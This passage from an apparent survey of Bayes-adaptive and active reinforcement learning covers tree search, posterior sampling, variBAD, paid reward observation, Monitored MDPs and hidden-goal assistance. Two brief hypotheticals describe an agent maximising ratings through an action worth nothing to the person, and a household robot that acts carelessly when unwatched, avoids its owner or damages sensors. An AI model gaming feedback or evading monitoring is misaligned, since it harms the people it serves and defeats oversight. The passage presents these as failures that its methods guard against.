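If the agent starts with the known arm, it learns nothing, and each of the two pulls gives an average reward of 1/2, for a total of 1. The information from pulling the unknown arm first is therefore worth 1/12. A planner that uses only mean rewards can't distinguish between the two choices, because both arms have a mean of 0.5.

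The agent should even accept a lower immediate reward to learn. If the known arm gives a reward with probability p, where p is between 1/2 and 2/3, trying the unknown arm first is worth 5/6 + p/2, and staying with the known arm is worth 2p. The unknown arm is therefore the better first choice when p is below 5/9, where the two values are equal.

Information is worth more when the agent has more time to use it. With three pulls and p = 0.5, the best plan is worth 5/3, compared with 3/2 for the known arm alone, so the advantage doubles to 1/6. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) examines a version that never ends, with γ = 0.95 and a known arm that always pays 0.5. In this version, an agent with a uniform prior should pull the unknown arm again even if the first pull fails, although it expects only 1/3 from the next pull.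 With only two pulls in total, it should switch to the known arm after that failure.

A Bayes-optimal agent may never discover which arm is better. If θ is 0.8, the agent with two pulls sees a failure 20% of the time and stops pulling the better arm. It still maximises expected reward under its prior, because the expected benefit of learning more would not have exceeded the expected loss.

### Why exact planning is out of reach

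The two-step bandit has only a few possible histories, but larger problems quickly have too many. When transitions are unknown and any state can follow any other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues count |S|^t reachable hyper-states after t steps, where |S| is the number of physical states. With ten physical states, that is 10 billion hyper-states after ten steps.

An agent with known transitions and a finite list of candidate reward functions has a somewhat easier problem. If rewards are noiseless, each observed reward can only rule out candidates, so N candidates allow at most 2^N − 1 beliefs. This limit would be 1,023 for the ten candidates in the machine configuration task, but more than 10^30 for 100 candidates. With noisy rewards, the belief can take a new value after every observation.

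Bandits with independent arms are an exception. For each arm, the agent can compute a Gittins index, which is the sure payment per pull at which the agent would be indifferent between that payment and the arm. Pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal for discounted rewards over an unlimited time. No such shortcut exists for MDPs in general, because an action there also changes which rewards the agent can reach next.

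### Searching a tree of sampled models

Guez and colleagues' algorithm, Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), plans only from the agent's current hyper-state. It builds a tree of possible future histories by repeating the following simulation:

1. Draw one complete model from the current belief.
2. Move down the tree from the current history. At each history h, choose the action with the highest value of Q(h, a) + c √(log N(h) / N(h, a)), and let the sampled model generate the outcome. Q is the average total reward from earlier simulations, N counts visits, and c controls how often the search tries actions that currently look worse.
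3. On reaching a history outside the tree, add it and continue with a simple policy to get a rough estimate of the remaining reward.
4. Update the averages and the counts along the path.

When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest Q, updates its belief from the real outcome and starts again.

The algorithm never applies Bayes' rule inside the tree, which saves a lot of computation, but the simulations still account for what the agent would learn. In the bandit, suppose many simulations each draw a θ and pull the unknown arm. Simulations with a high θ succeed more often, so high values of θ are more common among the simulations that continue from a success. In that group, θ has density 2θ, which is the posterior, and the next pull succeeds in 2/3 of the simulations. Guez and colleagues prove that this works in general. The proof requires that the choice of action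 at each history not depend on the sampled model, a condition that *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses.

BAMCP also generates only the parts of a model that a simulation needs. In a maze with 264 states, this made planning 35 times faster. The table compares BAMCP with three other Bayesian methods by average total reward. Each method had at most 0.25 seconds per step in the double-loop problem, 1 second in the grid and 1.5 seconds in the maze.

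| Method | Double loop, 9 states | Grid, 100 cells | Maze, 264 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | 387.6 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3, a tree search guided by upper and lower bounds | 382.2 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| SBOSS, which combines several sampled models optimistically | 371.5 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| BEB, which adds a bonus for rarely tried actions | 386.0 | 10.0 | 184.6 |

BAMCP leads slightly in the smallest problem and by a large margin in the maze, where the agent receives no reward for many steps. In the maze, BFS3's upper bounds stay too high until the search has expanded the whole tree to the depth of a solution. BAMCP needs only one simulation that happens to find a reward, and then it searches more in that direction. The other three methods also had an advantage, since their parameters were tuned separately for each problem.

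Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP approaches the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows, but they have no guarantee for a limited number. The search can take a long time to find a good plan if the actions needed to reach it mostly lead to low rewards. Convergence is also slow when two actions are almost equally good, as in their bandit, where an unknown arm with 16 successes and 18 failures has a Gittins index of 0.5044, barely above the sure 0.5.

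These experiments used known reward functions and unknown transitions. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), which studies rewards that the agent observes only if it accepts a penalty, describes this setup as common in Bayesian reinforcement learning. One of Guez and colleagues' tasks, set on an infinite grid, comes closer to an unknown reward function. The probability that a cell contains a reward of 1 is the product of two hidden numbers, one for its column and one for its row, so visiting a cell gives the agent information about every other cell in the same row or column. BAMCP collected more reward with more planning time, but did worse when the researchers swapped the priors for rows and columns.

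### Planning with a fixed sample of models

*Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Won and colleagues, 2012) presents MC-BRL, a method that samples models from the prior only once. It draws K models and builds a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, k), where k is the index of the true model among the samples. A standard solver then computes a complete policy before the agent starts to act, so the agent needs almost no computation while it acts. The designer can use any prior that is easy to sample from.

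Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much expected value the policy loses compared with the Bayes-optimal one. With probability at least 1 − τ, the loss is at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) √( 2 [ (n|O| + 2) ln n + n ln |A| + ln(4/τ) ] / K ) + δ

Here R_max is the largest possible reward or penalty, and |O| and |A| are the numbers of observations and actions. The policy is a graph with n nodes, and δ is the error of the POMDP solver. Policies with fewer nodes need fewer samples, but the limit is loose even for a small policy. With ten nodes, five observations, two actions, τ = 0.05 and 1,000 models, the square root is 0.51, so the guarantee allows a loss of half the range of possible values.

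The method was tested on a chain of five states where each of the two actions sometimes has the other's effect. An agent that knows the true model earns a total reward of 3,677 over 1,000 steps.

| Method | Two unknown probabilities | 40 unknown probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| MC-BRL, 10 models | 3,216 | 1,661 |
| MC-BRL, 1,000 models | 3,618 | 1,646 |
| Planning for the average model at each step | 3,257 | 3,078 |
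| MC-BRL, 10 models including the true one | – | 3,655 |

With two unknown probabilities, 1,000 sampled models were enough to bring the reward close to the maximum. With 40 unknown probabilities, no sampled model was close to the true one, and sampling more models didn't help. A method that never deliberately explores, but updates its belief and replans for the average model at each step, earned almost twice as much. When the researchers added the true model to the sample, even ten models were enough.

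The same problem can arise when an agent plans with a fixed list of candidate reward functions. The agent can identify the best match on the list, but it will never learn a reward function that the list leaves out. BAMCP draws new models from its updated belief at every step, so it can approach the true model as evidence accumulates, provided its prior doesn't rule that model out.

### Posterior sampling

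Posterior sampling takes much less computation than either kind of planning over beliefs. The agent draws one model from its belief, computes the optimal policy as if that model were known to be correct, and follows the policy for a while, often one episode. It then updates its belief and draws again. Thompson proposed the idea for bandits in 1933, and Strens extended it to MDPs in 2000. BAMCP also draws one model per simulation, but it chooses each action by averaging over thousands of simulations instead of relying on a single draw.

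The agent explores because an uncertain belief produces varied samples. In the two-step bandit, it pulls the unknown arm whenever the sampled θ is above 0.5. The probability of this is 1/2 on the first pull, then 3/4 after a success and 1/4 after a failure. The agent's expected total is 49/48, so it gains only a quarter of the 1/12 that the information is worth.

Over many pulls, the losses become relatively small. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a result by Russo and Van Roy that, in a bandit with K arms and T pulls, posterior sampling earns on average at most √(KHT / 2) less than an agent that always pulls the best arm. Here H is the entropy of the agent's initial belief about which arm is best. With ten arms that are equally likely to be best, rewards between 0 and 1 and 1,000 pulls, the limit is about 107. A more informative initial belief has lower entropy, which lowers the limit.

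However, posterior sampling does not account for how much time is left. In the three-action problem, the sampling agent always picks A or B first, which earns 10 or −10, because C, which always earns 1, is not optimal under either candidate. This works well if the agent can choose many times, since the first reward reveals the true function. But if it can choose only once, it should take C, because picking A or B earns 0 on average.

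An agent that acts by posterior sampling also never takes an action whose only benefit is information, such as asking a question, even if the answer would be reliable and easy to get. The agent treats the model it has sampled as certainly true, so the answer has no value to it.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared posterior sampling with Bayes-optimal behaviour on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent starts in a corner and has to find a hidden goal. It earns 1 for each step on the goal and loses 0.1 for each step elsewhere. Each episode lasts 15 steps, after which the agent returns to the start. A Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells systematically and, from the second episode, does as well as an agent that knows the goal. A posterior-sampling agent picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route to it and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already ruled out. It needed six episodes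 to reach the same level.

### Networks trained across many tasks

Zintgraf and colleagues' own method, variBAD, moves most of the computation to a training phase. The designer has to supply a large number of related tasks, for example grids with the goal in different places. The system consists of three neural networks:

- The encoder is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time. It reads the agent's states, actions and rewards so far and produces a mean and a spread for each of a few numbers that describe the task. These means and spreads represent the belief.
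- The decoder predicts rewards and state changes from this description, including those that still lie in the agent's future. Zintgraf and colleagues use it only in training, to make the encoder keep the information that distinguishes one task from another.
- The policy network chooses an action from the physical state and the encoder's output. They train it by reinforcement learning to maximise the total reward over several episodes of the same task.

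The training tasks take the place of an explicit prior. In the bandit, suppose the designer trains the networks on many unknown arms, with θ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Among the arms that pay on the first pull, two thirds also pay on the second. To predict well, the decoder must therefore learn to give a probability of 2/3 after one success, as Bayes' rule does, although nobody programmed the rule. In a new task, the agent runs the encoder and the policy, with no search or further training.

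Averaged over 20 training runs on the 5 × 5 grid, variBAD matched the agent that knows the goal from the third episode onward. The Bayes-optimal agent did so one episode earlier, and posterior sampling three episodes later. (Zintgraf and colleagues say they trained variBAD for four episodes, but give the total as 45 steps, which is only three episodes of 15.) The decoder's predictions also made the belief readable, ruling out each cell the agent had visited until it found the goal.

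They then tested four tasks with simulated walking robots. In one, the robot had to find out whether to run forwards or backwards. Only variBAD and RL², an earlier method with a recurrent network but no decoder, adapted within the first episode. PEARL, which resembles posterior sampling, did well only from the third episode onwards.

These results apply to new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. Outside that distribution, Zintgraf and colleagues expect two failures: the encoder may infer the wrong belief, and the policy may not have learned how to act on a belief that did not occur in training. Unlike BAMCP, variBAD has no proof that more computation brings it closer to the Bayes-optimal policy.

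VariBAD is still a common reference point. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which traces the developments leading to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, describes it as the landmark among methods that infer the task. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it as a baseline, along with HyperX, a successor that adds exploration bonuses for tasks where rewards are rare.

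de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASeD*, combine a learned belief like variBAD's with planning. Before each action, the agent simulates a number of possible futures in parallel and updates the belief in each one. It then copies the promising futures and drops the others. In a gridworld with unknown rewards, the agent learned significantly better as the researchers increased the search from eight futures of one step to 32 futures of four steps. In a second task, which was to find the best input to an unknown function, raising the number of futures from eight to 32 made the results slightly worse. de Vries and colleagues suggest that the noise from a small sample had helped the agent explore.

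They present the method as more efficient than earlier ones, but the experiments can't show this. The only competitor was a version of RL², which failed to learn in their set-up, possibly because it was poorly tuned. They describe the results as preliminary. The comparison of different planning times is more informative, because it tests the method against itself over 30 training runs.

*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the Bayes-adaptive idea to language models that solve problems step by step. Its algorithm, BARL, trains a model to switch strategies when the outcomes it observes are evidence against the current one. BARL reportedly outperformed standard reinforcement learning on synthetic and mathematical tasks and used tokens more efficiently.

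### When the agent can't see its reward

All these methods assume that the agent observes the true reward after each action. Otherwise, it sees only the next physical state s′, whose probability T(s′ | s, a) is the same under every candidate reward function. That probability therefore cancels out of Bayes' rule, the belief stays at b, and the agent is back to planning for the mean reward. It can still learn unknown transitions, but it learns nothing about the rewards unless its prior links the two.

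When rewards are hidden, the value of the best plan in the two-step bandit falls from 13/12 to 1, because the agent can pull the unknown arm without finding out whether it gave a reward. If the agent faces the three-action problem twice, the value falls from 10 to 2. With visible rewards, it can try A and then choose correctly, but without them it should take C both times. Posterior sampling gets an average reward of 0 because it keeps drawing from a belief that never changes, so it gambles on A or B every time.

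This is the normal situation when the reward stands for a person's wishes. An online shop can measure its profit, but an assistant that recommends flats can't measure how happy its user is with the one she chose. It may see that she signed the lease, or it may get a rating from her. These are observations, and the agent needs a response model to work out what they imply about the reward function. If o is such an observation and b_o is the belief after it, the Bellman equation becomes

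V(s, b) = max_a [ m_b(s, a) + γ Σ_o Σ_s′ P(o | s, a, b) T(s′ | s, a) V(s′, b_o) ]

assuming that o depends on the action and the reward function but not on s′. The agent now learns from o but still maximises the mean reward m_b.

Using the rating as the reward would be a mistake. Suppose the three-action problem has a fourth action, D, which is worth 0 to the person under either reward function but always leads her to give a rating of 10. Her ratings for the other actions equal their true rewards. Over two steps, an agent that maximises ratings will choose D twice for a total rating of 20, and the person gets nothing. An agent that treats ratings as evidence learns nothing from D's rating, because its model predicts a 10 under either reward function. It tries A or B first and then chooses correctly, which is worth 10 to her on average.

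Networks like variBAD's could in principle be adapted to this setting. The designer chooses the reward function of each training task, so can compute the true rewards during training even if the agent won't see them later. The encoder could take a simulated person's ratings or answers as input in place of the rewards. The agent's belief would then be only as accurate as the simulation of how people respond.

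## Paying to observe rewards

An agent may have to pay to see its reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, by Schulze and Evans, gives the example of a medical trial that compares two cheap treatments. Having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. If the two treatments look almost equally good after 200 patients, another evaluation may not be worth the money, but an ordinary bandit formulation cannot represent that cost.

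Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, which they first presented at a workshop in 2016, define the problem as follows. At each step, the agent chooses an action a_t and decides whether to look at its reward (i_t = 1) or not (i_t = 0). Each look costs a fixed amount c, and the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

Σ_t [ R(s_t, a_t) − c i_t ]

The agent earns the reward whether or not it pays to observe it, just as a treatment helps or harms a patient even if no doctor evaluates them. If the agent pays, it sees the reward immediately, but only for the action it has just taken.

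If the agent faces the three-action problem twice, trying A and paying c to see the result is worth 10 − c on average, compared with 2 for taking C both times. The agent should therefore pay if c is less than 8.

### Why common learning methods never pay

Looking changes neither the reward nor the next state. In any model that the agent treats as known, an action with a look is therefore worth exactly c less than the same action without one. This defeats several standard methods:

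- An optimistic agent adds a bonus to uncertain rewards and then acts as if the resulting model were correct. In that model, it has nothing left to learn.
- A posterior-sampling agent does the same with the model it has drawn from its belief.
- A Q-learning agent, which estimates the value of each action from experience, finds that looking always lowers its return and learns to stop.

An agent that computes the EVOI of one look at a time can also stop too early. Suppose a known arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the agent considers every success probability equally likely for an unknown arm. One observed success raises its estimate for the unknown arm to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so a single look can't change its choice and the EVOI is zero. But two successes raise the estimate to 3/4. With 200 pulls and c = 0.5, an agent that looks at the unknown arm up to twice, and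 returns to the known arm after any failure, expects a total of 142.3, compared with 140 for an agent that never looks.

In a bandit, the optimal agent pays to observe rewards for some number of steps and then never pays again. Krueger and colleagues explain that an agent that doesn't pay has the same belief at the next step but less time left, so information can only have become less valuable. Deciding when to stop is difficult. For K arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and n pulls, the exact solution requires a number of belief states that grows as n^(2K), which is about 10^48 for six arms and 10,000 pulls.

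Charging for observations also increases the agent's loss when two arms are nearly equal. If the arms differ by a small gap g, the agent needs about 1/g² observations to tell them apart. In an ordinary bandit, it loses at most g on each observation, so the total is about 1/g. With a fee, each observation costs c however small the gap is, so the total is about c/g². If the agent gives up on telling the arms apart, it can lose g on each of the n pulls. The worst gap is the one where learning and giving up lose the same amount. At that gap, the loss relative to always pulling the best arm grows as n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit and n^(2/3) when the agent has to pay. For a million pulls, ignoring constants, these are 1,000 and 10,000.

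### When to stop looking

Krueger and colleagues propose a rule for bandits called the mind-changing cost heuristic. The agent estimates the number m of looks in a row that would bring the second-best arm level with the best one. It also computes L, the total reward it expects to lose if it commits to the best-looking arm now. It pays only if

c m < α L

where α is a parameter that the designer sets. Otherwise, it commits to that arm for good. In the example with the known arm, this rule can recognise the value of two successive looks, because it compares the cost of changing the agent's mind with the benefit over all the remaining pulls.

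They tested the heuristic over 10,000 pulls with a fee of 2 or 50. It never quite beat the other algorithms, but its performance was less sensitive to the fee. In a six-armed bandit, it did slightly better than an agent that stopped observing rewards at a fixed time chosen in advance, and the exact value of α mattered much less than the exact stopping time.

In an MDP, the agent can also save money by not looking in states that it can't avoid. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so the reward for being in that position can't favour one policy over another. R(s, a) cancels from the difference between two policies' values if both have the same weight w(s, a), which is the discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. This argument assumes that the reward isn't evidence about other rewards. If there are two candidate reward functions, and an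 unavoidable state gives 3 under one and 0 under the other, one look there identifies the true function.

Krueger and colleagues compared two ways to decide how many times the agent should look at each action. Both used posterior sampling to choose the actions themselves. The simulation method tries several numbers in environments drawn from the agent's belief and picks the one with the best result. The information-value method calculates a separate number for each state and action:

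N(s, a) = k E VOI(s, a) / c

Here E is the number of episodes left, VOI(s, a) is the value of knowing that reward exactly, and k controls how readily the agent pays. The agents ran for 4,096 episodes with a fee of 1 or 10.

The information-value method did better in a Y-shaped environment where only the last two states' rewards were worth observing. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, it collected more reward than the simulation method but observed rewards so often that, after fees, the simulation method did better overall. Never observing rewards also did remarkably well in the chain when the fee was high, probably because the task was hard and the agent's prior was optimistic. Krueger and colleagues caution that these experiments are not a rigorous evaluation of the algorithms.

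### Tree search with paid observations

Schulze and Evans turn the problem into a Bayes-adaptive MDP. They double the set of actions, so that the agent can take each action with or without observing the reward, and add a blank observation, ⊥, which leaves the agent's belief unchanged. In principle, the tree-search algorithm BAMCP can then account for both the fee and the benefit of observing when it plans.

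With a realistic number of simulations, however, BAMCP almost never pays to observe a reward. Outside its search tree, it relies on a simple Q-learning policy that learns only from rewards the agent has actually observed. If the agent hasn't paid for any, this policy can't use the information from a simulated observation, so the observation appears worthless. The agent then doesn't pay, and the policy never improves.

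Schulze and Evans' version, BAMCP++, makes two changes:

1. Each simulation starts with its own copy of the Q-learning policy, which also learns from the simulated rewards that the agent pays to see. If one arm pays well in the simulation, the policy pulls it more often in the simulated future.
2. The search runs several simulations from a new position before it chooses which actions to explore further. This makes the estimates less noisy and stops the search from dismissing a look because of one unlucky simulation.

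The first test of both algorithms used a bandit with two arms that paid 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Observing the reward from a pull cost 0.5, and both algorithms ran 200,000 simulations per decision. With more than 15 pulls, BAMCP++ usually earned about as much as an agent that always pulled the better arm and paid for three observations. BAMCP's earnings were closer to those of an agent that chose arms at random. With 30 pulls, BAMCP almost never paid to observe a reward, although a Bayes-optimal agent would have observed the rewards from the first few pulls.

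BAMCP++ also failed when there was little time to recover the fee. With 12 pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent would pay to look, but BAMCP++ did not reliably do so. With so few pulls, paying is worthwhile only if the agent then makes almost no mistakes, and most simulated futures include mistakes. Even with 15 pulls and 100,000 simulations, the search wrongly estimated that not looking was better.

The same difficulty arises when rewards are free to observe, as in the double-loop problem, where BAMCP narrowly led Guez and colleagues' comparison. When Schulze and Evans lengthened the loops from four steps to as many as ten, BAMCP's performance fell to that of a simple Q-learning agent. In both cases, exploration reduces reward at first, and the search finds its benefit only by simulating a long period of using what the agent learned.

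Schulze and Evans's larger tests included random MDPs with five states and three actions, and two kinds of fork problem. In a Late Fork problem, the agent has a choice only at the end of each episode, so it should observe only the rewards there. In an Early Fork problem, it chooses at the start, and all the later rewards depend on that choice. They compared BAMCP++ with two Q-learning agents. One used the mind-changing cost heuristic, and the other, called First-N, observed the reward for each action in each state the first N times it took that action there.

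| Problem | BAMCP++ | Mind-changing cost | First-N | Highest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random MDPs | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 | – |
| Late Fork, length 4, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 | 30 |
| Early Fork, length 5, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 | 30 |
| Late Fork, length 4, 50 episodes | 45.2 | 41.7 | 46.3 | 50 |
| Early Fork, length 5, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 | 50 |

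On the random MDPs, BAMCP++ earned more without observing rewards more often, but it had the advantage of a prior that exactly matched the distribution that generated these MDPs. With 50 episodes, First-N was better on every fork problem. The gap was largest on the longest one, where the agent had to plan over 250 steps with the same number of simulations as before. First-N makes unnecessary observations at the start, but over 50 episodes it has time to make up for them. The same N also worked reasonably well everywhere because all the rewards were 0 or 1. If some rewards were much noisier than others, the agent would have to observe those more often.

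### Monitored MDPs

In many workplaces and homes, an agent can't always observe its reward by paying a fixed fee. A household robot may get feedback only when its owner is at home or when it is near a working sensor. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen et al., 2024) models this with a second process, the monitor, which has its own state s^m, actions a^m and reward r^m. The monitor's state could record whether the owner is at home, and its reward could be the cost of running a sensor. The monitor's next state depends on its current state and action and on what the agent does in the environment.

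After each step, the agent observes either the true environment reward r^e or a blank, ⊥, depending on the monitor's state and action. It still tries to maximise the expected value of

Σ_t γ^t (r^e_t + r^m_t)

including all the environment rewards that it never sees. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor has a single state and two actions, "look" with a reward of −c and "don't look" with a reward of 0.

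An agent that treats an unobserved reward as zero will learn the wrong behaviour. If spilling water earns −5 when the owner is watching and appears to earn 0 when she is out, the agent has no reason to be careful while alone. It may even learn to avoid its owner or damage the sensors. In a Monitored MDP, the spill counts as −5 whether or not the agent observes the reward, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it.

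In a Monitored MDP, the robot may have to walk to a sensor or press a button before it can learn anything, whereas in Cohn and colleagues' model of delayed questions, which also has a second process, the robot's work can't affect that process. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how having to act to observe rewards can trap an optimistic agent. A corridor has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right, and the agent starts near the small one. To see what a coin is worth, it must first press a button, which carries a penalty. The agent initially expects the same high reward from both coins, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. Because it doesn't see the reward, its estimate stays high, and it takes the small coin again in every episode.

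Their algorithm, Directed Exploration-Exploitation, avoids this by exploring without regard to expected reward. At each step t, it finds the combination of state and action, including those of the monitor, that the agent has tried least often. If the agent has tried that combination N times and log t / N is above a threshold, the agent heads for it. Otherwise, the agent takes the action that looks best. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent needs about 69 visits to each combination by step 1,000 but only about 138 by step 1,000,000, so it explores less often over time. The agent eventually learns the optimal policy if it can keep reaching every combination, can see every environment reward in at least one of them, and never sees a false reward.

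### Rewards that the agent can never see

If some rewards always stay hidden, the agent can't determine which of several reward functions is correct, however much it explores. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) call a problem solvable if one policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent can't rule out, and unsolvable otherwise. A problem is hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one of these reward functions, as when the agent never sees any rewards.

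*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) defines solvability more strictly, so a problem is unsolvable if there is even one reward the agent can never see. Under Mohammedalamen and Bowling's definition, the problem can still be solvable if that reward is in an unavoidable state, because it doesn't affect which policy is best.

For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues define optimal behaviour by the worst case. They replace every reward the agent can never see with the lowest possible reward, r_min, and call the best policy for the resulting MDP minimax-optimal. In their example, one path leads to gold and another to a snake. A third leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never sees which, so it should take the gold.

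A Bayesian agent would instead plan for the mean reward. If the gold is worth 5, and the hidden path gives 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, the path's mean reward is 8, so the agent takes it. The worst-case rule also differs from minimax regret. If the best visible option is worth −9, the worst-case agent chooses it because the hidden path could give −10. An agent that minimises its maximum regret takes the hidden path, which could be at most 1 worse than the visible option but up to 19 better.

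Pessimism about unseen rewards can discourage the agent from looking for those that it could see with more effort. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore alternate between two kinds of episode. In an "optimise" episode, the agent assumes r_min for rewards it has never seen and is optimistic about everything else that it is still estimating. In an "observe" episode, it ignores the task and tries to see new rewards. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it assumes that the next attempt could succeed with probability as high as

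1 − exp(−β / n)

where β sets the confidence level. With β = 3, this is 0.95 after one failure, 0.26 after ten and 0.03 after 100, so the agent gradually loses interest in rewards that it may never see.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal value on all but about

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. |S| and |A| are the numbers of joint states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and ρ is the lowest probability, other than zero, of seeing a reward. If the hardest reward to see appears on 5% of attempts instead of every time, the limit is 20 times higher. They also show that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. The dependence on |S| looks too favourable when rewards are easy to see, because the theorem allows a number of observe episodes that grows with |S|².

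In one experiment, the agent had to cross a grid to a treasure worth 1 while avoiding a snake worth −10. It could see rewards only after turning on a monitor that reduced its reward by 0.2 per step, and some cells always hid their rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues' agent learned the minimax-optimal policy even when the monitor revealed a reward only 5% of the time. It learned about 30% faster if it knew in advance how the monitor worked. Directed Exploration-Exploitation kept visiting the cells with hidden rewards because it never corrected its random initial estimates of them. Pessimistic initial estimates would have prevented this.

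The hidden cells in this test were worth −10, so the agent's pessimism was correct. The experiment doesn't show how much an agent would lose by avoiding hidden rewards that are good. Across 48 benchmark problems, Kazemipour and colleagues' method did better than Directed Exploration-Exploitation on 43 and about as well on the other five. They tuned its parameters by hand for each environment instead of using the theorem's values.

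### Judging actions that nobody monitors

These guarantees treat each reward as unrelated to the others. In practice, an agent can often predict a hidden reward from similar ones it has seen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling train a neural network to predict environment rewards from the ones the agent observes. A second network then learns which actions to take, using the predicted rewards in place of the real ones.

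They tested this on a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10 × 10 grid. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. With the reward model, the robot learned near-optimal policies even in some environments that are formally unsolvable. Two simpler approaches, which replaced unobserved rewards with zeros or discarded the steps without an observed reward, could lead to worse policies.

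The prediction can also be wrong. A robot that has only seen rewards for watering ferns might water a cactus in a room that nobody monitors. To make the robot more cautious, Mohammedalamen and Bowling train several reward models to represent its uncertainty. At each update, they sample N models and improve the policy's average performance under the k models in which it does worst. If five models predict rewards of 1, 1, 1, −1 and −1 for watering an unfamiliar plant, the overall average is 0.2, so a robot with k = 5 waters it. With k = 2, the robot uses the average of the two lowest predictions, which is −1, and leaves the plant alone. Setting k = N means planning for the mean reward, while a small k comes closer to the worst-case rule.

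### Exploring first and asking for labels later

An agent can also separate exploration from reward learning completely. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, propose a method that needs no prior belief over reward functions:

1. The agent explores for many episodes without any rewards. It favours actions whose outcomes it is unsure about and records the states and actions it encounters.
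2. It selects a small number of these state–action pairs and asks a person whether each action was good or bad.
3. It fits a reward function to the answers and plans a policy from the recorded data, without acting in the environment again.

The agent chooses questions by repeatedly adding the state–action pair on which two possible response models could differ most while still nearly agreeing on every pair already selected. This choice doesn't depend on the answers, so the person can answer all the questions in one batch.

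Suppose each episode has H steps. With high probability, the method finds a policy within ε of the optimal value after a number of questions of order

H d² / Δ²

ignoring logarithms. Here d measures the complexity of the class of response models, and is at most proportional to the number of features if the model is linear. Δ is the margin by which the person's answers are better than chance. If she is right at least 80% of the time about every action, Δ is 0.3.

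The required accuracy ε doesn't appear in this bound because each true reward is either 0 or 1, so enough answers let the agent recover it exactly. The remaining error comes from estimating the transitions, so a more accurate policy requires more exploration but no more questions. For a small ε, halving it roughly quadruples the number of episodes.

This assumes that the true response model belongs to the class the agent considers, and that the person is more likely right than wrong about every action. It also assumes that the environment has either a small number of states or transitions that are linear in known, non-negative features. Kong and Yang extend the result to rewards with a few evenly spaced levels. If rewards could take any value, the agent would generally need more answers to learn a more accurate policy.

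The smaller the margin Δ, the more answers an agent may need. By a standard bound, an agent that asks about one action repeatedly and takes the majority answer needs at most 26 answers to be 99% sure when Δ = 0.3, but may need about 920 when Δ = 0.05. Kong and Yang's agent can do better by combining answers about actions with similar features. If every action has its own unrelated reward, their bound shows no such benefit, and asking about each action separately has a better guarantee.

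In a small simulation with a linear reward function, the agent needed about 70 questions to get within 0.02 of the optimal value, compared with about 200 for an agent that didn't choose its questions actively. With Δ = 0.05, getting within 0.01 took about 150 questions and 2,000 steps in the environment.

After the first phase, the agent can learn a new task by asking new questions about the same recorded data. But Kong and Yang don't count the rewards it earns or loses while it explores, so the method suits a simulator better than a medical trial. The agent also tries to recover the whole reward function, including the parts that don't affect the choice of policy. In a Late Fork problem, it would ask as many questions about each unavoidable step as about the fork.

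## Learning from a person who acts in the same environment

So far, people have mostly helped the agent by answering questions or judging results. A person who works on the same task also provides evidence of what she wants through her ordinary actions. If she starts laying bricks in a square, an agent watching her can guess that she wants walls there and start on the far side.

### Hidden goals

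*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that helps a person who has one of a finite number of goals, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find. The two take turns. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not her goal, which stays the same throughout the episode. Rewards are defined from her point of view, so the assistant has the same objective as she does.

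This model is called a hidden-goal MDP. It includes a response model π(a | s, g), the probability that the person takes action a in state s if her goal is g. The response model doesn't have to assume that she acts optimally. After each of her actions, the assistant updates its belief about her goal by Bayes' rule.

A hidden-goal MDP is a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden and the goal never changes. Fern and colleagues prove that, despite these restrictions, solving one is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even if every action has a deterministic outcome, because the person's choices can still be random. In the cases that make the problem so hard, which Fern and colleagues consider unrealistic, the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

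They therefore also study a narrower problem. Before each of the person's moves, the assistant offers to help with one move. If that move suits her goal, she accepts and gains a bonus of 1. Otherwise she ignores the offer and loses nothing. A myopic assistant, which always makes the offer she is most likely to accept, misses on average at most H more bonuses than one given her goal, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the initial belief about the goal.

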